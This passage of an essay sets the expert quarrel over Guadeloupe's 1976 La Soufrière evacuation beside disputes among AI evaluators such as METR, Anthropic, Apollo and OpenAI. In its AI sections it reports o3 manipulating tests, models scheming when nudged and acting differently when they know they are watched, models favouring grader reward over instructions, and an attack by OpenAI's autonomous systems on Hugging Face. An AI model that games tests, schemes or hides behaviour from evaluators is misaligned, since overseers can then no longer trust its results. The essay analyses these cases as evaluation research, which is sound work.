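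If the volcanologists had been unanimous and equally wrong, people would still have lost animals, spent their savings and slept in crowded schools. Better accommodation might therefore help as much in the next evacuation as better forecasts. De Vanssay recommended housing people from the same commune near one another, in separate homes if possible.

### Whom did they believe?

When she asked whom people would trust for information about the volcano, 74% chose scientists, 37% radio or television, 35% people they considered well informed, and 19% newspapers. Only 13% said outright that they would not trust scientists, compared with 30% for newspapers. Even so, in answer to another question, 79% said the press had been useful during the crisis, though about a quarter also called it dangerous.

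The evacuees had some reason to be wary of the news. Journalists who had missed a flight over the volcano recreated it in a studio, with sound effects, and word soon got out. Official news also gave grounds for suspicion. Each day the observatory gave its results to the prefecture, which issued a statement for the evening broadcast, sometimes after removing information. De Vanssay gives radon measurements as an example. Evacuees often said that somebody was hiding something from them.

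Trust in scientists was high considering that they had argued in public for months, but it did not extend to all of them. Some respondents who ticked "scientists" added conditions, such as "but not M. Allègre" or "scientists like Haroun Tazieff". Tazieff was the clear favourite, and by December 1976 some evacuees had decided to name a house or an unborn child "Haroun" or "Tazieff".

People surely trusted Tazieff partly because he had been right. But that doesn't explain why a mother in Gourbeyre wrote that she would trust Feuillard and Tazieff but not Brousse, since Feuillard and Brousse had both advised the evacuation. She may have trusted Feuillard because he was from the Antilles and lived beside the volcano, while Brousse had arrived from Paris two days before the evacuation. One reply can't establish this, but the explanation fits a complaint in the local newspaper in November 1976 that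 people accepted without question whatever an expert from mainland France said. The writer wanted Guadeloupeans to have the means to monitor their own volcano.

### Suspicion that came before the evacuation

Many people in Basse-Terre believed that the authorities had prolonged the evacuation to let their side of the island decline. In March 1976, months before the first explosion, residents already feared that officials would use the volcano as an excuse to stop investing in the area.

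Basse-Terre had been declining relative to Pointe-à-Pitre since at least 1954, long before the evacuation. In 1967, Basse-Terre, Saint-Claude and Baillif together had 31,469 inhabitants, 11% of Guadeloupe's population, while the Pointe-à-Pitre area had 42%. The gap had widened further by 1974. Pointe-à-Pitre was the only place in Guadeloupe that attracted much business.

Two public statements in October 1976 made the suspicion more believable. The president of Guadeloupe's economic and social council said that La Soufrière was an opportunity to rethink the territory's development, and the prefect replied that nothing would be quite as it had been. A shopkeeper who had not been allowed home for two months could easily have taken these remarks as signs of a plan. But any official might say something similar after a long disruption, and neither remark shows that anyone kept people away for economic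 reasons.

A group formed that autumn to defend Basse-Terre, but it broke up in the aftermath of a street demonstration. The argument over abandoning the town as the capital ended on 1 December, when the government offices reopened there. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the theory, because a government that wanted to move the capital is unlikely to have brought its offices back at the first opportunity.

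The evacuation still did economic damage. The residents' long absence reinforced the banana trade's move to Pointe-à-Pitre and so contributed to Basse-Terre's decline. It is hard to say how much of that decline would have happened anyway, given the trend over the previous twenty years.

De Vanssay did not ask directly whether the evacuation had served political ends. The number who thought the danger was exaggerated is a poor substitute, because someone could believe the danger in August was real and still suspect the government's motives in November. Her survey does show that people thought little of the administration. Of those who gave an opinion, 61% called the preparations for another evacuation inadequate, although officials had widened roads and were replacing one-lane bridges.

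Many of these critics worked for the state. In one group of 29 replies from Saint-Claude, 13 people called the preparations inadequate, and 8 of the 13 were civil servants, including 5 teachers. The new plan required teachers to take their pupils to assembly points instead of joining their own families, and many resented this. Others wanted to distance themselves from an administration that their neighbours regarded as foreign. Their answers are therefore weak evidence of what they thought of volcanologists.

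Officials had also shown a safety film in schools and held evacuation drills. She doubted that this would last, because people tend to ignore advice from a government they do not consider their own.

### Forty years later

Reghezza-Zitt, Benitez and Devès (2020), in *Vivre avec la mémoire de la catastrophe*, studied how people remembered the crisis. During two visits, in 2017 and 2019, they held 60 individual interviews and three group discussions. Most participants had been young adults in 1976 and still lived near the volcano, and more than 80% were women. The researchers found many participants through associations for older people.

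All the interviewees from Basse-Terre brought up 1976 without prompting and remembered exactly where they had been. Many slipped into the present tense when they described the explosion of 8 July, and some cried. They recalled fear in July, when day turned to night, and a heavier, more anxious mood on 15 August, when cars left nose to tail and one person was reminded of a funeral procession. One woman said she left that morning, went home the same evening and shut herself in so that the house would look empty.

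People who remembered the scientists' quarrel described it mainly as a source of anxiety. One woman spoke of "this war between the scientists" and said that nobody knew who was right. Another remembered listening to "the two professors" and worrying because they disagreed. In these passages, at least, people described not knowing what to do and did not comment on the worth of volcanology.

Many interviewees now trust the people who monitor the volcano. A 70-year-old man said he was not worried because La Soufrière was closely watched, and that he would leave if told to. A 76-year-old thought it was one of the best-monitored volcanoes. Others preferred not to know, or said that nothing could be done about natural disasters, which Reghezza-Zitt and colleagues interpret as fatalism rather than confidence. They do not report how many people felt each way.

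The interviews probably make people seem more trusting than they are, because the researchers spoke mainly to those who had stayed, and anyone who had lost all confidence in the authorities or the monitoring had had forty years to move away. But the interviews do show that people could live through the false alarm and the quarrel without lasting distrust. The crisis also taught some people that the volcano was active. Several said that before 1976 they had thought it was extinct, and all of them now expected to have to leave again one day.

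Resentment of Grande-Terre has persisted more than resentment of scientists. Several interviewees still remembered the taunt "magma" and complaints that they smelled of sulphur. The island's economic centre kept shifting towards Grande-Terre after the crisis, and Reghezza-Zitt and colleagues found that this still fed a sense of injustice in Basse-Terre.

### The false alarm or the quarrel?

Everyone in the evacuated zone experienced the false alarm and the quarrel together, so neither study can fully separate their effects. The two probably damaged trust in somewhat different ways, because a false alarm gives people a reason to doubt the next warning even if every scientist supports it, while a quarrel makes them consider which scientist a warning comes from.

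The survey shows signs that both the evacuation and the quarrel affected trust. The respondents who thought the danger was exaggerated or absent probably learned this from the false alarm, since they had little way of knowing it in August 1976. The remarks about Allègre, Brousse and Tazieff reflect the quarrel. Trust in scientists as a group remained high, which suggests that the quarrel mainly led people to choose sides.

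The public sided with Tazieff because the alarm turned out to be false. If a pyroclastic flow had reached Saint-Claude, he would have been remembered as the man who told people in July not to worry, and few would have named a child after him.

People in Grande-Terre could have been a useful comparison, because they followed the same quarrel in the same newspapers but did not have to leave home. If they trusted scientists as much as the evacuees did, the evacuation itself probably did little extra harm to trust. But De Vanssay did not survey them, and Reghezza-Zitt and colleagues interviewed only about ten.

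There is a little evidence on whether people would have reacted better to a single scientist who admitted being unsure. In March 1976, Tazieff said that the danger was neither imminent nor certain and protested about the observatory's lack of equipment. Two years later, one respondent wrote that the danger had been unpredictable "for lack of means", and another would trust only scientists who had the means. They had understood why the forecast was uncertain and blamed the shortage of equipment. By contrast, a teacher said the press had been dangerous because it carried too much contradictory information.

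This makes sense, because a one in eight chance of a large eruption gives people a single estimate to act on. When one professor predicts a catastrophe and another dismisses it, people have to decide which professor is better, and most have no way of doing that. But a few written comments are weak evidence, and Tazieff's popularity owed a lot to his later, much more confident reassurances. A proper test would give similar groups either one scientist's range of outcomes or two conflicting forecasts, and compare how many people would leave.

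### The volcano and its anniversary

Earthquakes and steam emissions at the volcano have slowly increased since 1992, and a particularly strong earthquake occurred in April 2018. Scientists have far better instruments than they had in 1976, so the interviewees who trust monitoring have some reason to. But good instruments do not guarantee that scientists will agree, and more people now live on the volcano's slopes. Even a repeat of the 1976 steam explosions would be difficult for the authorities to manage.

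The public had few places to learn about the crisis when Reghezza-Zitt and colleagues visited. Saint-Claude had a mural from the fortieth anniversary, and Fort Delgrès, in the town of Basse-Terre, had a small permanent exhibition of old newspapers and recorded testimony. They counted about ten visitors in an hour. Signs along the path up the volcano explained its vents and fractures but did not highlight the 1976 crisis, and tourists at the national park's visitor centre were surprised to find no leaflets about the volcano.

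The fiftieth anniversary brought more attention. Parc national de la Guadeloupe (2025) describes two public evenings in 2025. On 27 October, the observatory presented what it had learned from decades of monitoring, and people from Guadeloupe and Montserrat gave their own accounts. On 25 November, the park and the prefecture showed a documentary and discussed how they would handle a future crisis.

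IPGP (2026) announced a public day at Fort Delgrès for 8 July 2026, exactly fifty years after the first explosion, with workshops, films, debates and witnesses of the crisis. Parc national de la Guadeloupe (2026) had already announced an evening in Saint-Claude for 5 February, with the prefect present, to bring together former evacuees and the people who had taken them in. The evening was meant to address the ill feeling between the two halves of the island.

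## How do AI evaluators disagree over ambiguous results?

Anyone with access to an AI model can give it the same task a thousand times, which is an advantage over the volcanologists of 1976, who could not repeat the explosion of 8 July. AI evaluators still disagree, partly because they test models in different ways and partly because a test score does not directly show how much harm a model could do.

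### Why the same model gets different results

A model's score depends on its instructions, its tools and how long it has to work. Evaluators call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation". METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced models, had little time to examine OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores. A low score may therefore mean only that the tester stopped too early. A high score is usually easier to interpret, but METR also found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour.

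Some low scores come from confusing instructions. *Spatial-IQ* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, guards against this by starting with very easy cases, such as a single object or two stacked objects, and attributes any failure on them to the prompt rather than the model. But easy cases can't show whether a model would have done better on the hard ones with more help.

Tests of how a model behaves depend even more on the tester's choices than tests of what it can do. OpenAI and Anthropic once tested each other's models in simulated high-stakes situations. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such scenarios involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", so no single team could explore them all. Two competent teams could therefore choose different scenarios and reach different verdicts.

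Evaluators also have to decide how many tries to allow. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. If each try is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

One evaluator could report that the model nearly always fails, and another that it will probably succeed if someone keeps trying. The chance of success falls, however, when a task needs several steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes five steps without a mistake only 59% of the time. Which figure matters depends on the harm. Someone trying to break into a computer can often fail many times with little consequence, whereas a mistake in a laboratory may ruin weeks of work.

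When evaluators compare a model with people, whether it is above or below "human level" can depend on whom they recruited and how much they paid them. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which introduces a set of reasoning puzzles, describes this problem with an earlier version of the puzzles. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Other researchers tested online workers on the public tasks, but differences in motivation, time limits and how the puzzles appeared on screen made the results hard to compare.

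A test saturates when the best models get nearly everything right, and it then stops being useful. In August 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic was less confident in this rating because its best tests had saturated. When tests saturate, evaluators have to rely more on surveys, interviews and trends, which leave more room for disagreement.

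### A conclusion that METR accepted and a case it did not

Anthropic and METR have disagreed several times about how much AI can speed up AI research. If each model helps build a more capable successor, AI could progress too fast for safety work and outside checks to keep up.

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

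Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially long before automating it completely, which Anthropic's argument left out.

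METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because, since the model's release, METR had tested the model itself and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The lack of reports was reasonable evidence because the model had been available to the public for months. It would be much weaker evidence for a model that only Anthropic's staff could use.

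METR also had information that other readers did not. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists material it took into account from a previous review, including five passages missing from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### Had AI doubled the speed of research?

The next disagreement was over how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

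The private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an account of the dispute, says that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

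METR was right about this. An estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error gives almost no reason to think the true figure is below two. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold.

Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models should have triggered the company's early-warning threshold for AI research. METR's formal review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

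Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the changes since February. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold, such as finding that the old one measured the wrong thing, but a developer that both sets the threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it has a conflict of interest. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also expects developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that has technically stayed below the threshold. He would prefer them to honour the thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count.

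### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR examined the question more closely when its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

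METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At the new rate, one year brings about as much progress as two years did before.

This ratio depended heavily on how METR did the analysis:

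| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times the old rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about difficulty. METR found that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The figure of 1.4 also has more than one explanation. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

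Even if progress had doubled, AI might not have been the cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with other factors playing a larger part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

These figures allow a rough check on Anthropic's claim. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have been 1.2 times as fast. AI had therefore multiplied the rate of progress by

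2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7.

That is below two, but if the overall rate had tripled, which METR would not have found surprising, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Anthropic's claim was also about the speed of research, whereas METR measured how fast the models were improving. AI assistance does not directly supply more computing power, so research may have to speed up by more than the models' rate of improvement does. METR's estimates, which are for October and not July, are therefore compatible with both Anthropic's answer and METR's suspicion that the company had crossed the threshold.

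The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear instructions and gradable answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant but says it is unclear how well the finding applies to more complex work. A model can be good at running experiments but poor at choosing which ones are worth running.

### Disagreement within each team

The dispute was within METR and Anthropic as well as between them. Most, but not all, of the METR team concluded that progress had roughly doubled. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers in both organisations were very uncertain.

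Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, published his own estimate of how much AI was helping Anthropic's researchers. He noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude had checked his mathematics but no second person had. This openness makes it harder to present one evaluator's opinion as the whole organisation's. In 1976, by contrast, the three scientists who advised evacuation issued a single joint statement, and nobody outside could tell whether they were equally sure.

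Anthropic staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, where they voted with emoji on Slack. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The polls probably attracted people enthusiastic about the model, and respondents may have been thinking of the tasks where it helped most.

AI can make someone 12 times faster at some tasks but much less than 12 times faster overall. Suppose half of a two-hour job is coding and the other half is something AI can't speed up, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times faster, that hour shrinks to 5 minutes and the whole job takes 65 minutes, so the person is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding could not make them more than twice as fast, a limit that readers also raised when discussing Kwa's estimate.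 People who say "12 times" and people who say "about twice" may therefore agree on the facts but be measuring different things.

None of this precisely measures how far the experts agreed. Separate estimates from each member of a team, like those Hincks and colleagues collected for La Soufrière, are more useful than knowing that most of the team accepted one estimate. They would have shown where the experts disagreed.

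### The missing evidence

Outsiders could not easily judge who was right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

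Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote in a post, which Brinsa quotes from an Associated Press report, that AI was speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

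His argument is reasonable for some details. If the concern is that AI research is accelerating dangerously, publishing a guide to accelerating it would be a mistake. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies to a particular passage.

The press concentrated on the doubling. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, stated in its summary line that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The line omitted the range of 1.3 to 3 and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Specialist writers were more careful. Bot Mutiny put the redactions in its headline, and Brinsa complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Some people in the field responded to METR's findings by calling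 for new regulation.

Such disputes may become harder to settle. Two weeks after the assessment, METR staff published an update on the public models' ability to do AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Do experiments show that models scheme?

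The METR dispute was about how capable models had become, and another is about whether they are inclined to scheme. In AI safety, scheming means secretly and strategically pursuing goals that a model's developers or users do not want. Evaluators usually test for it by giving a model a goal and simulating a situation where deceiving people or evading their oversight would help achieve it.

Apollo Research, a London evaluation organisation, tested six leading models in this way in December 2024. It reports in *Scheming research* that several could scheme "when strongly nudged to pursue a goal".

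In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised research on AI scheming, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. All twelve authors worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also evaluates models. They thought the ape researchers had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing. They urged scheming researchers to avoid the same mistakes and proposed ways to make the work more rigorous.

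The disagreement depends partly on whether a test is meant to show what a model can do or what it tends to do. One clear case shows that a model can scheme, just as one clear piece of new pumice would have shown that magma had reached the surface of La Soufrière. It doesn't show that the model schemes often or would do so without being pushed. Apollo's summary claims only that models can scheme, and it includes the condition about nudging. The criticism applies much more strongly to anyone who drops that condition and concludes that models are already plotting against people.

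To measure a tendency, researchers need to know how often the behaviour occurs and how that changes when they remove the nudge or the conflict of goals. This is easier with AI models than with apes because researchers can restart a model from the same state and run thousands of trials. The reliance on anecdotes is therefore easier to fix than the lack of a theory, since more trials can show how often a model hides something but not whether "scheming" is the right word for it.

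Summerfield and colleagues worried that researchers were reading too much into bad behaviour, but researchers can also read too much into good behaviour. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's joint work with OpenAI has shown that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen. A model may therefore pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's August report lists as one of its limitations that models may be aware of evaluation more often than the company believes. So a clean result that reassures one evaluator can make another suspicious.

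Apollo's more recent research partly answers the complaint about anecdotes, whether or not Apollo meant it to. Apollo and OpenAI studied how models change during reinforcement learning, in which a grader rewards good answers. They found that as training continued, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. Comparing models at different stages of training is better evidence than a single striking transcript because it can reveal a trend. Apollo evidently agrees that the field needs a firmer basis, since it has also published a piece called "We Need A Science of Scheming".

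Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the US Senate. Politicians may find it hard to distinguish evidence that an AI system can do something from evidence that it tends to do it, particularly if they hear about the most dramatic examples first.

### Who may publish a dissenting result?

An outside evaluator can contradict a developer in public only if the terms of access allow it. These terms changed considerably at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

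In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also tested the model during ten working days of access.

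In October, METR staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. But readers can check this only when a review is published, and if a developer vetoed one, they might never learn that it existed.

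Anthropic had already announced a different arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October. The company said that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it did, because it could not make all the relevant information public. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the six evaluators' published conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can still require redactions.

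The November publications were an early test of the new terms. METR publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether its models might have crossed a threshold, and Anthropic did not stop it. But the disagreement was fairly mild, since METR also said that the risk was low. It is still unknown how the arrangement would work if METR concluded that a model was dangerous.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo and Transluce have described their terms in some detail. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, set out its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

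| Evaluator and developer | Power over the report | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, September review | Anthropic could edit the text; METR approved it | Depended mostly on Anthropic's information |
| METR at Anthropic, October review | Anthropic could veto or redact it | Based only on Anthropic's internal report |
| METR at Anthropic, November assessment | No veto | Anthropic could redact anything non-public |
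| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions | No published results about models used only inside OpenAI |

All three evaluators are allowed to tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions. Readers who know that evidence is missing can then give those conclusions less weight. But if METR says that its most informative data are hidden, other experts still can't check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

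Transluce's restriction could matter most in a serious case. A developer's newest and most capable models are often available only to its staff, and if Transluce found something alarming in one, it could not publish the result. It would give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody other than the company's managers would know, but the public would have to trust the committee to act. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee.

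An evaluator's independence also depends on its interests. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Mowshowitz was less sure of the independence of Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. He cited a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He also thought Goodfire seemed more like a contractor than an assessor, because OpenAI's own researchers will be the main audience for its work.

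### Apollo and OpenAI argue over access

OpenAI's programme soon led to a public disagreement, before Apollo had any results. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Many safety researchers thought the November programme fell far short. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read the company's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who was not on an approved list approached Apollo's team, the team had to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.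 Von Arx thought talking to employees mattered because they can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing.

Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak had a personal grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such access worked. OpenAI replied that this kind of evaluation had no standards yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list.

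Mowshowitz agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment, but welcomed it as a voluntary step by OpenAI. Transluce had said from the start that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo had planned for six people to spend four months studying training, evaluations and the use of models inside OpenAI. The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training". *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale thought such limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's account a mischaracterisation.

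OpenAI's announcement gives some support to Apollo's complaint, because it describes more than one model. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company said that Apollo's first stage would include "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" (checkpoints are versions of a model saved partway through training). But "selected" leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, and Apollo had accepted an assignment with a limited scope. The two sides could have read the same terms differently in good faith.

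Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, and it used that right to complain openly while the assessment was still under way. By Varet's account, the scientists in Guadeloupe did not have that freedom.

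## Which ways of handling expert disagreement work, and do they suit AI evaluation?

The volcanologists of 1976 had no agreed way to settle their dispute, and neither did Apollo and OpenAI when they argued over access. Volcanologists have since tried several methods. Nobody has tested most of them properly, because dangerous eruptions are rare and no two crises are alike, but volcanologists have used them long enough to see some of their strengths and weaknesses.

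### Rules of conduct

The dispute over La Soufrière prompted a debate about whether volcanologists needed a professional code. The *Journal of Volcanology and Geothermal Research* published editorials and replies on this in 1978 and 1979. Contributors included Tomblin and four members of the 1976 international committee.

It took another twenty years for the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI) to issue guidelines. Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues (1999), in *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises*, start from the principle that a volcanologist's highest duty in a crisis is to public safety. They want every observatory to write a plan in advance that settles who leads, who speaks to the public and how the team deals with differences of interpretation. Their other advice includes these rules:

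- Scientists promptly share all their data with the team.
- Scientists from elsewhere ask the local team whether it wants their help, and stay away if it says no or doesn't answer.
- Visitors leave public statements to the local team.
- The team speaks to the public with one voice. It writes its forecasts down first, and uses probabilities instead of phrases like "high risk".
- Scientists ask officials not to demand zero risk, which would mean permanently evacuating the area around every potentially active volcano.

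A team can speak with one voice and still acknowledge disagreement. Newhall and colleagues want a neutral leader or spokesperson to explain important disagreements to the public. A visitor who can't accept the team's view should first ask the team to acknowledge the disagreement and let both sides present their case together. If the team refuses, the visitor has to decide whether speaking out would do more good than harm.

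Geist and Garcia (2000) objected in *Role of science and independent research during volcanic eruptions* that the emphasis on consensus left too little room for legitimate differences. They also thought keeping outsiders away would lose knowledge. At Mount St Helens in 1980, people unconnected to the official hazards team made many of the important observations of the mountain's collapse. The guidelines described past problems without naming the volcanoes or people involved, so readers could not judge how common the problems were.

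Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues (2000), in *Reply*, accepted that officials deserve to know the main points of disagreement and that censoring ideas is dangerous. But in their experience, public disputes between scientists quickly become contests between personalities. They still declined to name cases, because they expected endless arguments about the details, but said each problem had come up at least twice. This was tactful, but it means readers can't check the cases behind the guidelines, and nobody has shown that crises go better when scientists follow them.

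The events of 1976 show both the appeal and the risk of having experts speak with one voice. The public quarrel confused evacuees, but if Tazieff had kept his disagreement private when he returned, they would have heard only from people who thought the ash was full of fresh glass.

Some observatories now leave public communication to specialists. At the Seismic Research Centre in Trinidad, where Tomblin once worked, an outreach team manages all external communication. *More than a warning* describes the results as largely positive, but its evidence comes from the centre's own documents and interviews with seven of its staff, two of whom co-wrote the article. Those interviewed thought scientists still had to explain uncertainty and differing views themselves.

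### One reassuring message at L'Aquila

Small earthquakes had been shaking the area around L'Aquila, in central Italy, since October 2008. A technician who measured radon gas as a hobby was alarming people by warning of a larger earthquake. The head of Italy's civil protection department called the national commission on major risks to a meeting in the city on 31 March 2009. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) reports that the participants admitted the meeting's main purpose was to discuss how to reassure people.

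The commission's acting president was Franco Barberi, a volcanologist who had served on the 1976 committee and co-written the IAVCEI guidelines. According to the minutes, he concluded that there was no reason to regard a series of small shocks as the precursor of a strong one. This is weaker than saying that no strong earthquake would come, but the public heard something closer to the stronger claim. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of civil protection, said in a television interview that "the scientific community tells me there is no danger", because the small earthquakes were discharging energy. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that he recorded the interview a few hours before the experts met, and that it was broadcast afterwards. Viewers would naturally have taken his statement as the result of the meeting.

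An earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 308 people. Alexander investigated the case of a family of three who had gone outside after a strong foreshock about three hours earlier. The parents followed civil-protection advice to go back to bed, and died when their building failed. Their daughter slept in the car and survived.

In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts, including Barberi, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Alexander shows that the prosecutors accused them of giving the public incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information, though many scientists abroad thought the court was punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake. Physics World reports that the trial judge criticised their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation".

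An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. The experts' lawyers had argued that their clients were not responsible for his statements, and that nobody had proved a clear causal link between the meeting and what residents did. Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the acquittals a year later, according to INGV's *Verdict of the Supreme Court*. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

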